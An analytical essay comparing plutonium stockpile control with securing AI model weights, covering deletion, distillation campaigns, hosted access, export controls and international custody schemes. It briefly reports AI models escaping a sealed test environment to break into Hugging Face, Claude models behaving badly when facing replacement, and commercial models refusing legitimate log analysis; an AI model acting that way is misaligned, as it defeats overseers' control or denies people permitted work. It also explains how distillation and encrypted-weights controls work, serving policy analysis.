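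Since May 2025 American policy has been to use the surplus as fuel. President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop diluting it, except as needed to keep earlier promises to South Carolina, and to offer it to companies developing new kinds of reactor. In October 2025 the department invited them to apply for about 19 tonnes, or some 2,400 significant quantities. Several Democrats in Congress objected that this would put bomb material in private hands. Reactors would destroy some of the plutonium and leave the rest in used fuel. But the companies would first have to transport the plutonium and make it into fuel, which are the stages when it is easiest to steal. The order therefore raises the risk for some years and would lower it later if the reactors are built.

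### Getting exported material back

Governments have also tried to recall nuclear material after sending it abroad. Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, the United States supplied other countries with research reactors and the highly enriched uranium to fuel many of them. It later regretted spreading bomb material so widely and began to take it back.

Efforts to recall exported nuclear material have had mixed results. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that when officials tried in 1993 to locate an estimated 17,500 kg of American highly enriched uranium abroad, they could verify the location of 1,160 kg, or about 7%. The main American take-back programme covered only about 5,200 kg. Much of the rest was in Western Europe, where the owners had their own uses for it.

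If a government agrees to return its plutonium, however, doing so removes the danger from that place. In 2016, Japan shipped to the United States 331 kg of plutonium that Britain, the United States and France had supplied decades earlier for use in a research facility. Japanese scientists kept what they had learned from the experiments, but they could not have made a bomb from that knowledge alone.

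### Erasing a file and proving it

A developer can destroy its own copy of a model in minutes. Deleting a file normally removes only the entry that tells the computer where to find it, so the developer has to overwrite the data. At 2 GB a second, overwriting Kimi K3's 1,561 GB takes 13 minutes. If the developer has always kept the file encrypted, it only has to destroy the key, which is a few dozen bytes long.

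An inspector can even confirm that a particular disk no longer holds the model. Suppose the disk has room for 2,000 GB:

1. The inspector fills it with 2,000 GB of random numbers.
2. The inspector then sends a fresh secret value and asks for a hash of that value together with all the random numbers.
3. Nobody can compress random numbers, so a computer with no other storage can give the right answer only if the disk still holds every one of them. That leaves no room for the weights.

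The method depends on the inspector knowing about all the storage, so it can't rule out a second disk in a drawer. A large developer also has to track down backups, copies at other companies' data centres, and versions that its researchers have retrained. Even if it finds them all, it still has the training data and the recipe, so it could make a similar model again, probably for less than the first one cost.

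Proving that nothing remains is difficult with nuclear material too. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and disclosed this in 1993. IAEA inspectors spent months comparing its production records with the uranium it still had, and they found no sign that it had kept any back. This check was possible because South Africa could not have more uranium than it had produced or acquired, whereas a file can be copied any number of times.

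### After a public release

Once a developer has published a model's weights, deleting its own copy does not remove the copies other people have downloaded. AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". When LLaMA leaked in March 2023, Meta asked websites to take copies down. Some did, but people kept sharing the file on networks that no company controlled.

Even if almost everyone complied with a recall of model weights, it would not be enough. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it on request, 100 copies remain, and any one of those people can put it back online. The 1% who refuse are also likely to include the people a government worries about most. A state that recovers 99% of its exported plutonium, by contrast, has achieved nearly everything it wanted, because nobody can copy the missing 1% to recreate the full stock.

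Few people own enough chips to run the largest open-weight models, so many users reach them through companies that host them. Ament and colleagues used such companies for their Firefox experiments, and none stopped them. Short of a recall, a government could order hosts to drop a model or watch for attacks, which would hinder casual misuse. A determined group could still download the weights and rent its own servers.

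Some people defend releasing a model on the ground that equally capable weights are already free. The academy reasoned similarly that the larger, more accessible stock of plutonium in used fuel limits how much it is worth doing about the smaller stock. The argument is fair for any single release, but the limit for weights can rise with each new one, whereas only the owner of a reprocessing plant could exploit used fuel. If every developer may match the most dangerous free model, a developer that releases a slightly more dangerous one raises the limit for all the others.

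### Should a developer keep its retired models?

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and the company thought the promise might make this less likely. It also cited some users' attachment to particular models, researchers' interest in studying old ones, and the possibility that models have interests of their own, in which case deleting one might harm it.

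A critic can answer that a dangerous model should be deleted, since its weights, unlike plutonium, can be erased in 13 minutes. Every preserved copy is something to steal, and Anthropic admits that its security would not stop the most capable states. Its promise to keep the weights lasts as long as the company does, so the file has to be kept safe through decades of staff changes, takeovers and possible bankruptcy.

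The critic's worry is minor for most retired models. Within a year or so, an equally capable model is usually free to download, so a thief has little reason to steal the old one. A retired model also has no customers, so its owner can encrypt it, keep it on a disk with no network connection and require several people to unlock it.

The case for deletion is much stronger for a model that could help people create a threat with no good defence, such as a new disease. If other developers held back from making anything similar, its danger would outlast the usual open-weight lag, and the preserved file might be the only one of its kind. Anthropic could keep its general promise and still make an exception for such a model, ideally before giving it to anyone.

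Developers should decide before the first leak whether to delete a model's weights, because deletion does far less good afterwards. The thief's copy would still be dangerous, and the developer would lose useful evidence. Investigators need the original weights to compare with any suspicious model they find, and defenders need a working copy to learn what the stolen one can do.

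## Can the benefits be shared while the dangerous product is withheld?

Plutonium and model weights are both hard to recover once they have spread, so suppliers in both fields have looked for ways to sell the technology's benefits without giving buyers the dangerous product.

### Electricity without separated plutonium

In a typical nuclear arrangement, a supplier builds a reactor and sells the fuel for it, and the customer agrees not to reprocess that fuel after use. The customer gets electricity and never holds separated plutonium. Some suppliers also take the used fuel back. Russia completed Iran's first power reactor, at Bushehr, and supplies its fuel under a 2005 agreement that requires Iran to return the fuel after use.

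A reactor of that size produces roughly 20 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1% of that is plutonium, which comes to 200 kg, or 25 significant quantities. The fuel has to cool for several years before anyone can ship it, so the customer always has some plutonium on its territory. But this plutonium is still mixed with fission products, in large numbered assemblies that inspectors can count and film. A customer who broke the agreement would need a reprocessing plant, and other countries would have time to react while it was being built.

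The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, according to Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024). Most of these agreements require American consent before the customer enriches or reprocesses material that the United States supplied. The paper describes the customers as agreeing not to enrich uranium, but only the strictest agreements require that. The United Arab Emirates promised in 2009 neither to enrich nor to reprocess, and few other countries have done the same. Suppliers also rarely take back spent fuel from power reactors, because few governments want to import another country's nuclear waste.

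### Answers without weights

The AI counterpart is hosted access, in which the weights stay on the developer's servers and the customer receives only the model's answers. A law firm that wants its contracts summarised loses little by not having the weights.

Klyman and Piliero doubt that nuclear controls can work for AI, because AI has no clear line between civil and military use. A system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. A developer that hosts a model therefore has to judge each request, whereas a nuclear supplier doesn't need to ask what its customers do with their electricity. Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee that the leading companies detect and prevent misuse "with mixed success" and have to weigh prevention against keeping their products easy to use.

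The developer can stop a customer it catches misusing the model. A harder problem is that someone who collects enough of the model's answers can train another model to do many of the same things. Sharing a reactor's electricity doesn't carry this risk, because the customer receives no plutonium.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a strict form in 2015. A teacher continuing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" might give "Canberra" a probability of 92%, "Sydney" 6% and "Melbourne" 1%. In the strict form, the student learns to reproduce all these probabilities, so it also learns which wrong answers are more plausible.

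A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the word "Canberra". For this reason, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* prefers to describe today's practice as training on synthetic data, meaning text written by a model. It works roughly like this:

1. The student's developer collects prompts, such as programming problems. A typical set has about a million.
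2. The developer sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, including the step-by-step reasoning if the teacher reveals it.
3. It discards bad answers, such as programs that fail their tests.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, just as earlier training had the student predict ordinary text.
5. The student then practises on its own. In this stage, called reinforcement learning, a program scores the student's attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

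Distillation can require surprisingly little text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, into smaller ones. At four bytes per token, that is 16 GB, about a hundredth of the size of Kimi K3's weights. Limits on outgoing traffic can't stop distillation, because the developer has to send customers the answers they pay for.

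Training a student model on a top model's output can also be cheap. At $25 per million tokens, a plausible price for a top model, 4 billion tokens cost $100,000. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on those tokens once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations (6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 4 × 10⁹). One H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would need about 22 days, which costs about $1,100 at $2 an hour. A small group could afford this if it started from an open-weight student that someone else had already trained.

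Such a student would still be weaker than its teacher. Epoch AI gives scores for versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on R1's answers:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (hard science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

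The largest student kept about nine-tenths of the teacher's score on both tests. The smallest scored little better on GPQA than the roughly 25% expected from guessing. These tests probably overstate the students' ability, since a distilled model may do well on the kinds of problem it was trained on and worse elsewhere. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI's smaller "mini" models often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

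The teacher's protections mostly do not transfer. The student's developer can leave refusals out of the training data, and the teacher's filters aren't part of the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also reports, from the company's own research, that distillation can help a student gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning transfers and helps with almost everything. The company has an interest in making distillation look dangerous, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, the teacher's developer can't solve the problem by training the teacher to refuse dangerous questions.

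### The American advisory of September 2026

Distillation is an ordinary technique that developers use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds it throughout the training of that year's frontier models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of that model's terms of use.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say the companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late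 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China. The first three rows below are from its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), and the rest are from its September report.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | reported February 2026 | over 13 million |
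| Moonshot AI | reported February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | reported February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |

By July DeepSeek was sending more than 860,000 requests a day, over five times the number Anthropic had counted in DeepSeek's entire first campaign. Google has reported a smaller case of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026). Uren doubts that the American government's plans will worry Chinese developers much.

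We can't tell from these counts how much training data the companies ended up with. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot kept "at least a portion" of the exchanges.

China rejected the accusations the next day. Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that a foreign ministry spokesperson credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless and threatened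 countermeasures if the United States acted on them. The ministry also argued that American companies distil too, which is true but doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts and broken terms of use.

Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September, so the two American models could have contributed only to later versions, and only after mid-2025. The error does not affect Anthropic's separate evidence against DeepSeek, but it is a reason to treat the advisory's lists of models with some caution.

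The agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is also disputed. A White House adviser had made a similar accusation in July. Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked in reply that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports the joke and several experts' complaints that officials had offered no evidence.

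Xian's dates omit 9 to 12 June, when Fable was also on sale. Moonshot could not have trained K3 from scratch in either period, but it could have added some of Fable's answers near the end of training. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, who researches how developers train open models, judges from the timing that even so, Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3. The older Claude models are a more likely source, and Anthropic says the campaigns it traced targeted its Opus models.

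### How much distillation contributed

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI. That is good evidence that the companies value the data, but weak evidence of how much of their models' ability comes from it. A million good prompts is a normal size for a training set at this stage, so most of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges may have added little.

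The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* gives the agencies' view better support. Drawing on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, the American research institute concludes that distillation has become essential to the rise of Chinese models and mainly targets step-by-step reasoning, the most expensive ability to develop.

People who study or train models mostly give distillation a smaller role. According to Lambert, the teacher's answers mainly help the student get started in a new area, such as research-level physics. The long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning that follows now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) calls distilled data an excellent start for reasoning, but doesn't think losing it would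 hold Chinese developers back much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a "temporary setback", felt most by independent companies that lack the data of a large technology group.

Epoch AI guesses from limited evidence that distillation cuts the computing needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers also used other techniques, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. In another comparison, people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. A company with a tenth of its rival's computing power and a threefold saving would still be at a disadvantage of more than three to one.

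The White House's position in April was close to this. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that distillers could not reproduce the full abilities of American models but could sell similar ones for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). On present evidence, distillation has probably saved Chinese companies a lot of time and money, but calling it the core of their work is an overstatement.

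Hosted access therefore withholds less than a nuclear fuel contract does. Still, someone who distills the model gets only part of its ability and must already have a fairly good model to train, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once.

Developers can make distillation harder. Many already show only a summary of the model's reasoning, and Lambert says that answers without the full reasoning are much harder to train on. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies share information about suspicious accounts, since a distiller can spread its requests over several providers. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but an honest customer who is wrongly suspected could then pay for worse answers without knowing it.

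### Choosing who may use the model

A developer can go further and sell its strongest model only to customers it has approved. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Approved users were to find and repair flaws in important software under the Project Glasswing programme. Roughly 150 organisations are approved to use the model's successor, Mythos 5, according to the think tank ORF Middle East. The public gets Fable 5, the same model with safety filters.

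Restricting access seems to have stopped distillation of the restricted models. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, while seven Chinese developers had tried to distill models on general sale. An attempt could have gone unnoticed, but Anthropic can monitor 150 known customers far more easily than millions of unknown ones.

Restricting access to Mythos Preview did not stop others from catching up. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to it in hacking, apparently without training on its outputs. Z.ai had help from other models, though. Anthropic says Z.ai collected reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 in June, and the American agencies say it took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. To withhold everything useful, a developer would have to restrict its ordinary models too, which would leave it very little to sell, and its competitors would have to do the same.

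### Export controls on the file and on the service

Governments have also tried withholding model weights. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration placed the weights of some closed models under export control for the first time. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and a group of close allies. The rule exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models weaker than the best open one, because a stronger model was already available to download.

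The rule treated weights much as nuclear suppliers treat plutonium. It controlled where the file could go but left foreign customers free to query the model. It was never really tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. Officials said the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners.

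The next intervention applied to the service itself. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw them. Anthropic restored both on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system.

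The order showed how completely a government can control a hosted model. It took two of the world's strongest models away from their users within days of launch, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had published the weights. But competitors kept working while officials debated how to release Fable and Mythos. The Axios article *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* describes the excitement over Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, which users compared with Claude Opus 4.8. One security researcher told Axios that restricting the best American models could leave defenders less able to anticipate attacks.

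### Supply that someone else can cut off

A 19-day interruption inconveniences someone who uses a model to write emails, but it gives a government that runs its tax office or cyber defence on one a reason to want its own model.

Nuclear customers have had the same worry for decades. In 1974 the United States, then the main supplier of enriched uranium outside the Soviet bloc, stopped accepting new orders for enrichment because its plants were fully booked. Its commitments to some existing customers, including Brazil, became uncertain. The next year Brazil agreed to buy reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States had also promised India fuel for its reactors at Tarapur, but Congress changed the law after India's 1974 nuclear test, and the United States eventually stopped supplying the fuel. France took over as supplier in 1982.

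Iran bought a stake in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, in the 1970s but received no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution. Iranian officials have often cited this as a reason for Iran to enrich its own uranium.

These countries also had motives other than doubts about supply. India had separated plutonium years before the Americans cut off its fuel, and Brazil's armed forces later ran a secret nuclear programme. Iran secretly built an enrichment plant when it had no working power reactor to fuel. But an unreliable supplier gives honest customers a reason to build their own plants and gives dishonest ones a good excuse to do the same.

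Suppliers responded by trying to make the fuel market more dependable. The IAEA keeps a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to fill one large reactor. A country can buy from it if its supplier cuts it off for political reasons. A country that can count on this supply has a weaker case for its own enrichment plant, and the reserve gives it no plutonium.

AI customers are more exposed to a supply cutoff than reactor owners. A reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings, and its owner can store spare fuel. Customers of a hosted model lose access as soon as the developer switches it off, and they can't store answers to questions that have not come up yet.

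A customer can reduce the risk of being cut off by signing up with several developers, preferably in different countries. Suppliers could also promise not to cut off hospitals or power grids without notice, though a government order would override that promise. Some people propose that several states hold a model's weights jointly. For now, the simplest safeguard is to download an open-weight model, which keeps working whatever its developer or a foreign government decides. But large models still need chips, which relatively few countries can make.

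### What open release offers

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives the best practical argument for open weights. During an internal test, two OpenAI models escaped from their sealed environment and broke into the site's systems. According to Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, the intruders left more than 17,000 log entries, too many for Hugging Face's security team to read quickly. The team asked the strongest commercial models, including Fable 5, to analyse them, but the models refused because the logs were full of attack code and their filters couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker.

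The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which did the job and kept the stolen passwords in the logs in-house. Hugging Face was not on Anthropic's list of approved organisations, and OpenAI invited it into a similar programme only after the attack. Yadav points out that nobody can know in advance who the next victim will be, and that most developing countries cannot get onto such lists. He recommends that these countries build their cyber defences on open models.

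The wider benefits are harder to measure. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of the economic value of open-weight models and relied on related evidence. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost double the year before, with many new contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Open weights also let researchers study a model's internal workings and let small companies adapt a model without asking permission.

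Özcan and colleagues propose that developers share a model more widely as the evidence of its safety improves, and withhold the weights when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Licence terms are a poor substitute for withholding the weights. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

The Hugging Face case fits this approach. The team needed a competent model that would read attack code, and GLM-5.2 was good enough even though stronger models existed. The case strongly supports keeping capable open models available to defenders, but only weakly supports publishing a model that can do serious harm that freely available ones can't. Withholding such a model may give defenders only a few months, but they can use that time well, as they did with Mythos Preview. A developer that withholds a model for defenders' sake should approve more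 of them for access before they are attacked.

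## Could an international body hold the stock?

A foreign supplier can cut off its customers, and a customer that builds up its own stock alarms its neighbours. Placing the stock with an international body could avoid both problems. Governments have discussed doing this with plutonium since 1946 but have never done it.

### A power the IAEA has never used

The first proposal was the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in June 1946. It would have given an international authority ownership and control of uranium mines and of the plants that make bomb material. According to Berkhout's *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (1997), the Soviet Union saw the plan's inspections as a threat to its sovereignty and insisted that the Americans destroy their bombs first. Under Eisenhower's less ambitious Atoms for Peace proposal of 1953, governments would give some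 of their nuclear material to a new agency, which would distribute it for peaceful use.

That agency became the IAEA, and part of the idea survives in its founding treaty, the Statute of 1956. Article XII.A.5 covers, among other things, plutonium that a country recovers from used fuel. The agency may approve the method of reprocessing and require the country to use the plutonium only for peaceful research or in reactors that exist or are under construction. It may also require the country to deposit any excess with the agency, "in order to prevent stockpiling of these materials".

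These powers apply only to the agency's own projects and to arrangements whose parties have asked it for safeguards. The article also requires the agency to return deposited material promptly when the owner requests it for the same peaceful uses. It does not specify who decides whether a request meets that condition.

A deposit that the owner could withdraw at will would still have some value, because a request to withdraw it would be a warning. Given the IAEA's conversion times, the warning would be a few weeks at most, but it would come before the plutonium left the store. Berkhout notes that the IAEA has never acted on its rights to take custody of nuclear material.

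### The storage talks of 1978 to 1982

The IAEA's staff came close to proposing an international plutonium store in 1977. *International Plutonium Management*, an article in the agency's bulletin, pointed out that inspectors accounted for plutonium but did not limit how much a country collected. The staff expected the surplus to grow for the rest of the century. They thought the agency might now use Article XII.A.5, and that a store would cost little relative to its existing budget.

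In December 1978 the agency's director general convened a group of experts to design a scheme for international plutonium storage. They assumed that countries would hand over any separated plutonium they did not currently need for reactors, fuel-making or research under safeguards. According to Berkhout, they could not settle what counted as excess, where the stores would be, or when an owner could get its plutonium back.

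A country could reduce its excess plutonium on paper by announcing a large reactor programme. Choosing a site was also difficult, because the obvious places for a store were the reprocessing plants, where the host country's police would still guard the gate. Britain had one of the largest plants and took part in the talks, but a minister told Parliament that the government did not envisage storing plutonium from anyone else's reprocessing (Hansard, 1982).

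The main dispute was over the terms of release. In the strictest version, the IAEA would control all plutonium stocks continuously. An owner that wanted some back would submit a "statement of use", and the agency would judge whether the use was genuine before releasing anything. In the loosest version, countries would register their excess voluntarily and get it back immediately on request.

The group spent three years on a single plan. In early 1982, according to de Montmollin's *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage* (1983), several developing countries proposed a less restrictive plan, and three other countries responded with one stricter than the original. Turrentine (1983), of the American arms control agency, writes in *International Plutonium Storage* that some participants "broke ranks". The final report, in late 1982, presented all three plans without recommending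 any of them, and discussion then stopped for a decade.

A store that must return plutonium on request cannot stop a government that has decided to build a bomb, but one that may refuse gives foreign officials power over a country's fuel supply. Berkhout argues that schemes of this kind failed because governments did not expect enough extra security to make up for the lost sovereignty, and thought ordinary inspections were adequate.

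### Declarations instead of deposits

Talks resumed in Vienna in 1992. Japan was the chief sponsor because its own stock was growing and it wanted to reassure other countries. The United States tried to add a timetable for reducing civil plutonium, which the countries with large stocks rejected. It also wanted governments to declare their highly enriched uranium. European governments and Russia opposed this because the uranium, unlike plutonium, was a valuable commodity in international trade, and they considered stock information confidential.

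In late 1997 Belgium, Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland and the United States told the IAEA that they would follow common guidelines on plutonium. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998) reproduces the guidelines, which begin from each state's "sovereign responsibility" for its own material. None of the nine governments deposits plutonium with the agency. Each publishes its holdings once a year and considers the advantage of having few storage sites. Before it ships more than 50 grams of separated plutonium to another country in a year, it asks for a certificate of the intended use and timetable.

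Governments round the published totals to the nearest 100 kg, or 12.5 significant quantities, so the declarations can't reveal a theft. They are meant to promote openness, and outsiders couldn't follow the civil stock without them. The stock has kept growing despite the declarations. Berkhout put the surplus at about 150 tonnes in 1997, less than half of today's declared civil stock.

### What a developer would deposit

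A country that deposits 8 kg of plutonium with an international body no longer has it, but a developer that deposits a copy of its weights can keep using the model as before. A vault of model weights in Vienna would only hold backup copies and give thieves another place to steal them from. For weights, international custody has to mean that nobody can run the model unless others agree.

An international body could start by encrypting the weights. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format that does this, so that someone who copies the file can't use it without the key. The key is a single number, and whoever holds it effectively has the model. Five governments could each hold a fifth of its digits, but then losing one piece would lock the model for good, and any four governments together would have only a fifth of the digits left to guess.

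### How three out of five can share a key

Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979, avoids both problems. It works because determining a parabola takes at least three points.

Suppose the key is 4, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 13, so that 14 becomes 1. A computer picks two random numbers, here 3 and 1, and uses them to calculate a share for each holder:

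share = 4 + 3 × (holder's number) + 1 × (holder's number)²

| Holder | Sum | Share (remainder after dividing by 13) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 + 9 + 9 = 22 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 + 12 + 16 = 32 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 + 15 + 25 = 44 | 5 |

The computer then erases the key and the two random numbers. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key with a fixed formula:

key = 3 × (share 1) − 3 × (share 2) + (share 3) = 24 − 3 + 9 = 30, which leaves 4

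Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. Holders 2, 4 and 5 use 12, 8 and 7. Their sum is 12 + 48 + 35 = 95, which again leaves a remainder of 4.

If only holders 1 and 2 cooperate, they can work out that the key is 21 plus holder 3's share. That share could be anything from 0 to 12, and each value gives a different key, so all 13 possible keys remain equally likely, just as they are for someone who holds no shares.

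A real key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and each share is as long as the key, typically 32 bytes. The software firm private.me describes splitting the weights themselves in a similar way. But for a group one share short to learn nothing, each share must be as large as the weights, so five shares of Kimi K3 would take up 7.8 terabytes. Encrypting the file once and splitting the key is much simpler.

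The threshold also determines who can block access. If the threshold is three out of five, any three holders can unlock the model and any three can keep it locked. If all five had to agree, each would have a veto. The mathematics allows either rule, so people would still have to choose one, and the 1982 expert group could not agree on that choice for plutonium.

### Trust moves to the chip

Secret sharing protects the weights only until someone uses them. Once three holders have rebuilt the key, a computer decrypts the weights, and anyone who fully controls that computer can copy them and use the copy without the key.

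*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes confidential computing, the main technique for closing this gap. The processor runs a program in a sealed-off area and encrypts that area's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. It can also produce a signed statement of which program is running. Key-holders could send their shares only to a processor that had proved it was running the agreed program, and no person would see the whole key.

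The holders would then have to trust the chip's maker and anyone with physical access to the chip. Gekker and colleagues report that there is no common standard for checking such proofs across different makers' chips, and that most work so far covers running models rather than training them. The experts they consulted ranked confidential computing fourth among AI security priorities and a purpose-built, tamper-resistant module for holding weights eighth.

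*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sturdier hardware, with a tamper-proof enclosure around each AI chip and a second processor that enforces agreed rules. Weights could leave such a device only in encrypted form, and only other named devices could decrypt them. According to the paper, early versions may have to compromise on security. That matters here because the most likely attacker is the government of the country where the chips are.

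Another approach is to split the model among participants so that no one holds all of it. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), each participant runs only some of the model's layers. The pieces keep changing in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so pieces collected at different times don't fit together. The design assumes that most participants are honest. It would also be slow across continents. If each token has to pass through five countries and each step takes 50 milliseconds, the model generates four tokens a second for each user, and a thousand-token answer takes about four minutes.

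*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports a small trial of shared control by the British government institute AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. They put a model and a set of biology questions into a sealed computing environment, where each side could approve or refuse every computation and neither had to see the other's material. The evaluation took under two hours. The model was GPT-2, which has at most 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. The trial showed that two parties can agree on rules for sharing control and enforce them. It did not test whether the hardware would stop a determined thief, because GPT-2's weights were already public.

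Better chips don't help with copies made before the weights were encrypted. A developer that trained a model in the ordinary way has had readable weights on thousands of machines, and it cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. Joint custody is therefore far more convincing for a model that has been in the scheme since training began.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

The research organisation Forethought has worked out a plan of this kind for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the body that governments set up in the 1960s to own a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed at least another 12.5%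 from its partners. In 1973 the United States accepted a 40% cap on its votes.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the largest training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to build the AI. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches.

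The United States would hold 52% of the votes, which gives different results for different decisions:

| Decision | Could the United States do it alone? | Could the others do it without the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business (simple majority) | Yes | No |
| Releasing weights or deploying a model (two-thirds of votes and of founders) | No | No |
| Decrypting the weights (six of nine founders) | No | Yes |

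The last row looks like an oversight. American negotiators would be very unlikely to accept a lock that six allies could open without them, but requiring the American share plus any five others would easily fix this.

A seizure is harder to guard against. Forethought includes the encryption and the kill switches partly in case the United States takes over the data centres once AGI exists. If American troops occupied the American sites the day after six founders unlocked the model, the weights would already be decrypted and running, so the other founders' shares would no longer matter. Protection would then depend on whether the chips erase the weights when someone tampers with them, and whether the kill switches still work with soldiers in the building. The chips could be set to require fresh approval every day, which would limit the damage, but then every user of the model would depend on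 six governments agreeing every day.

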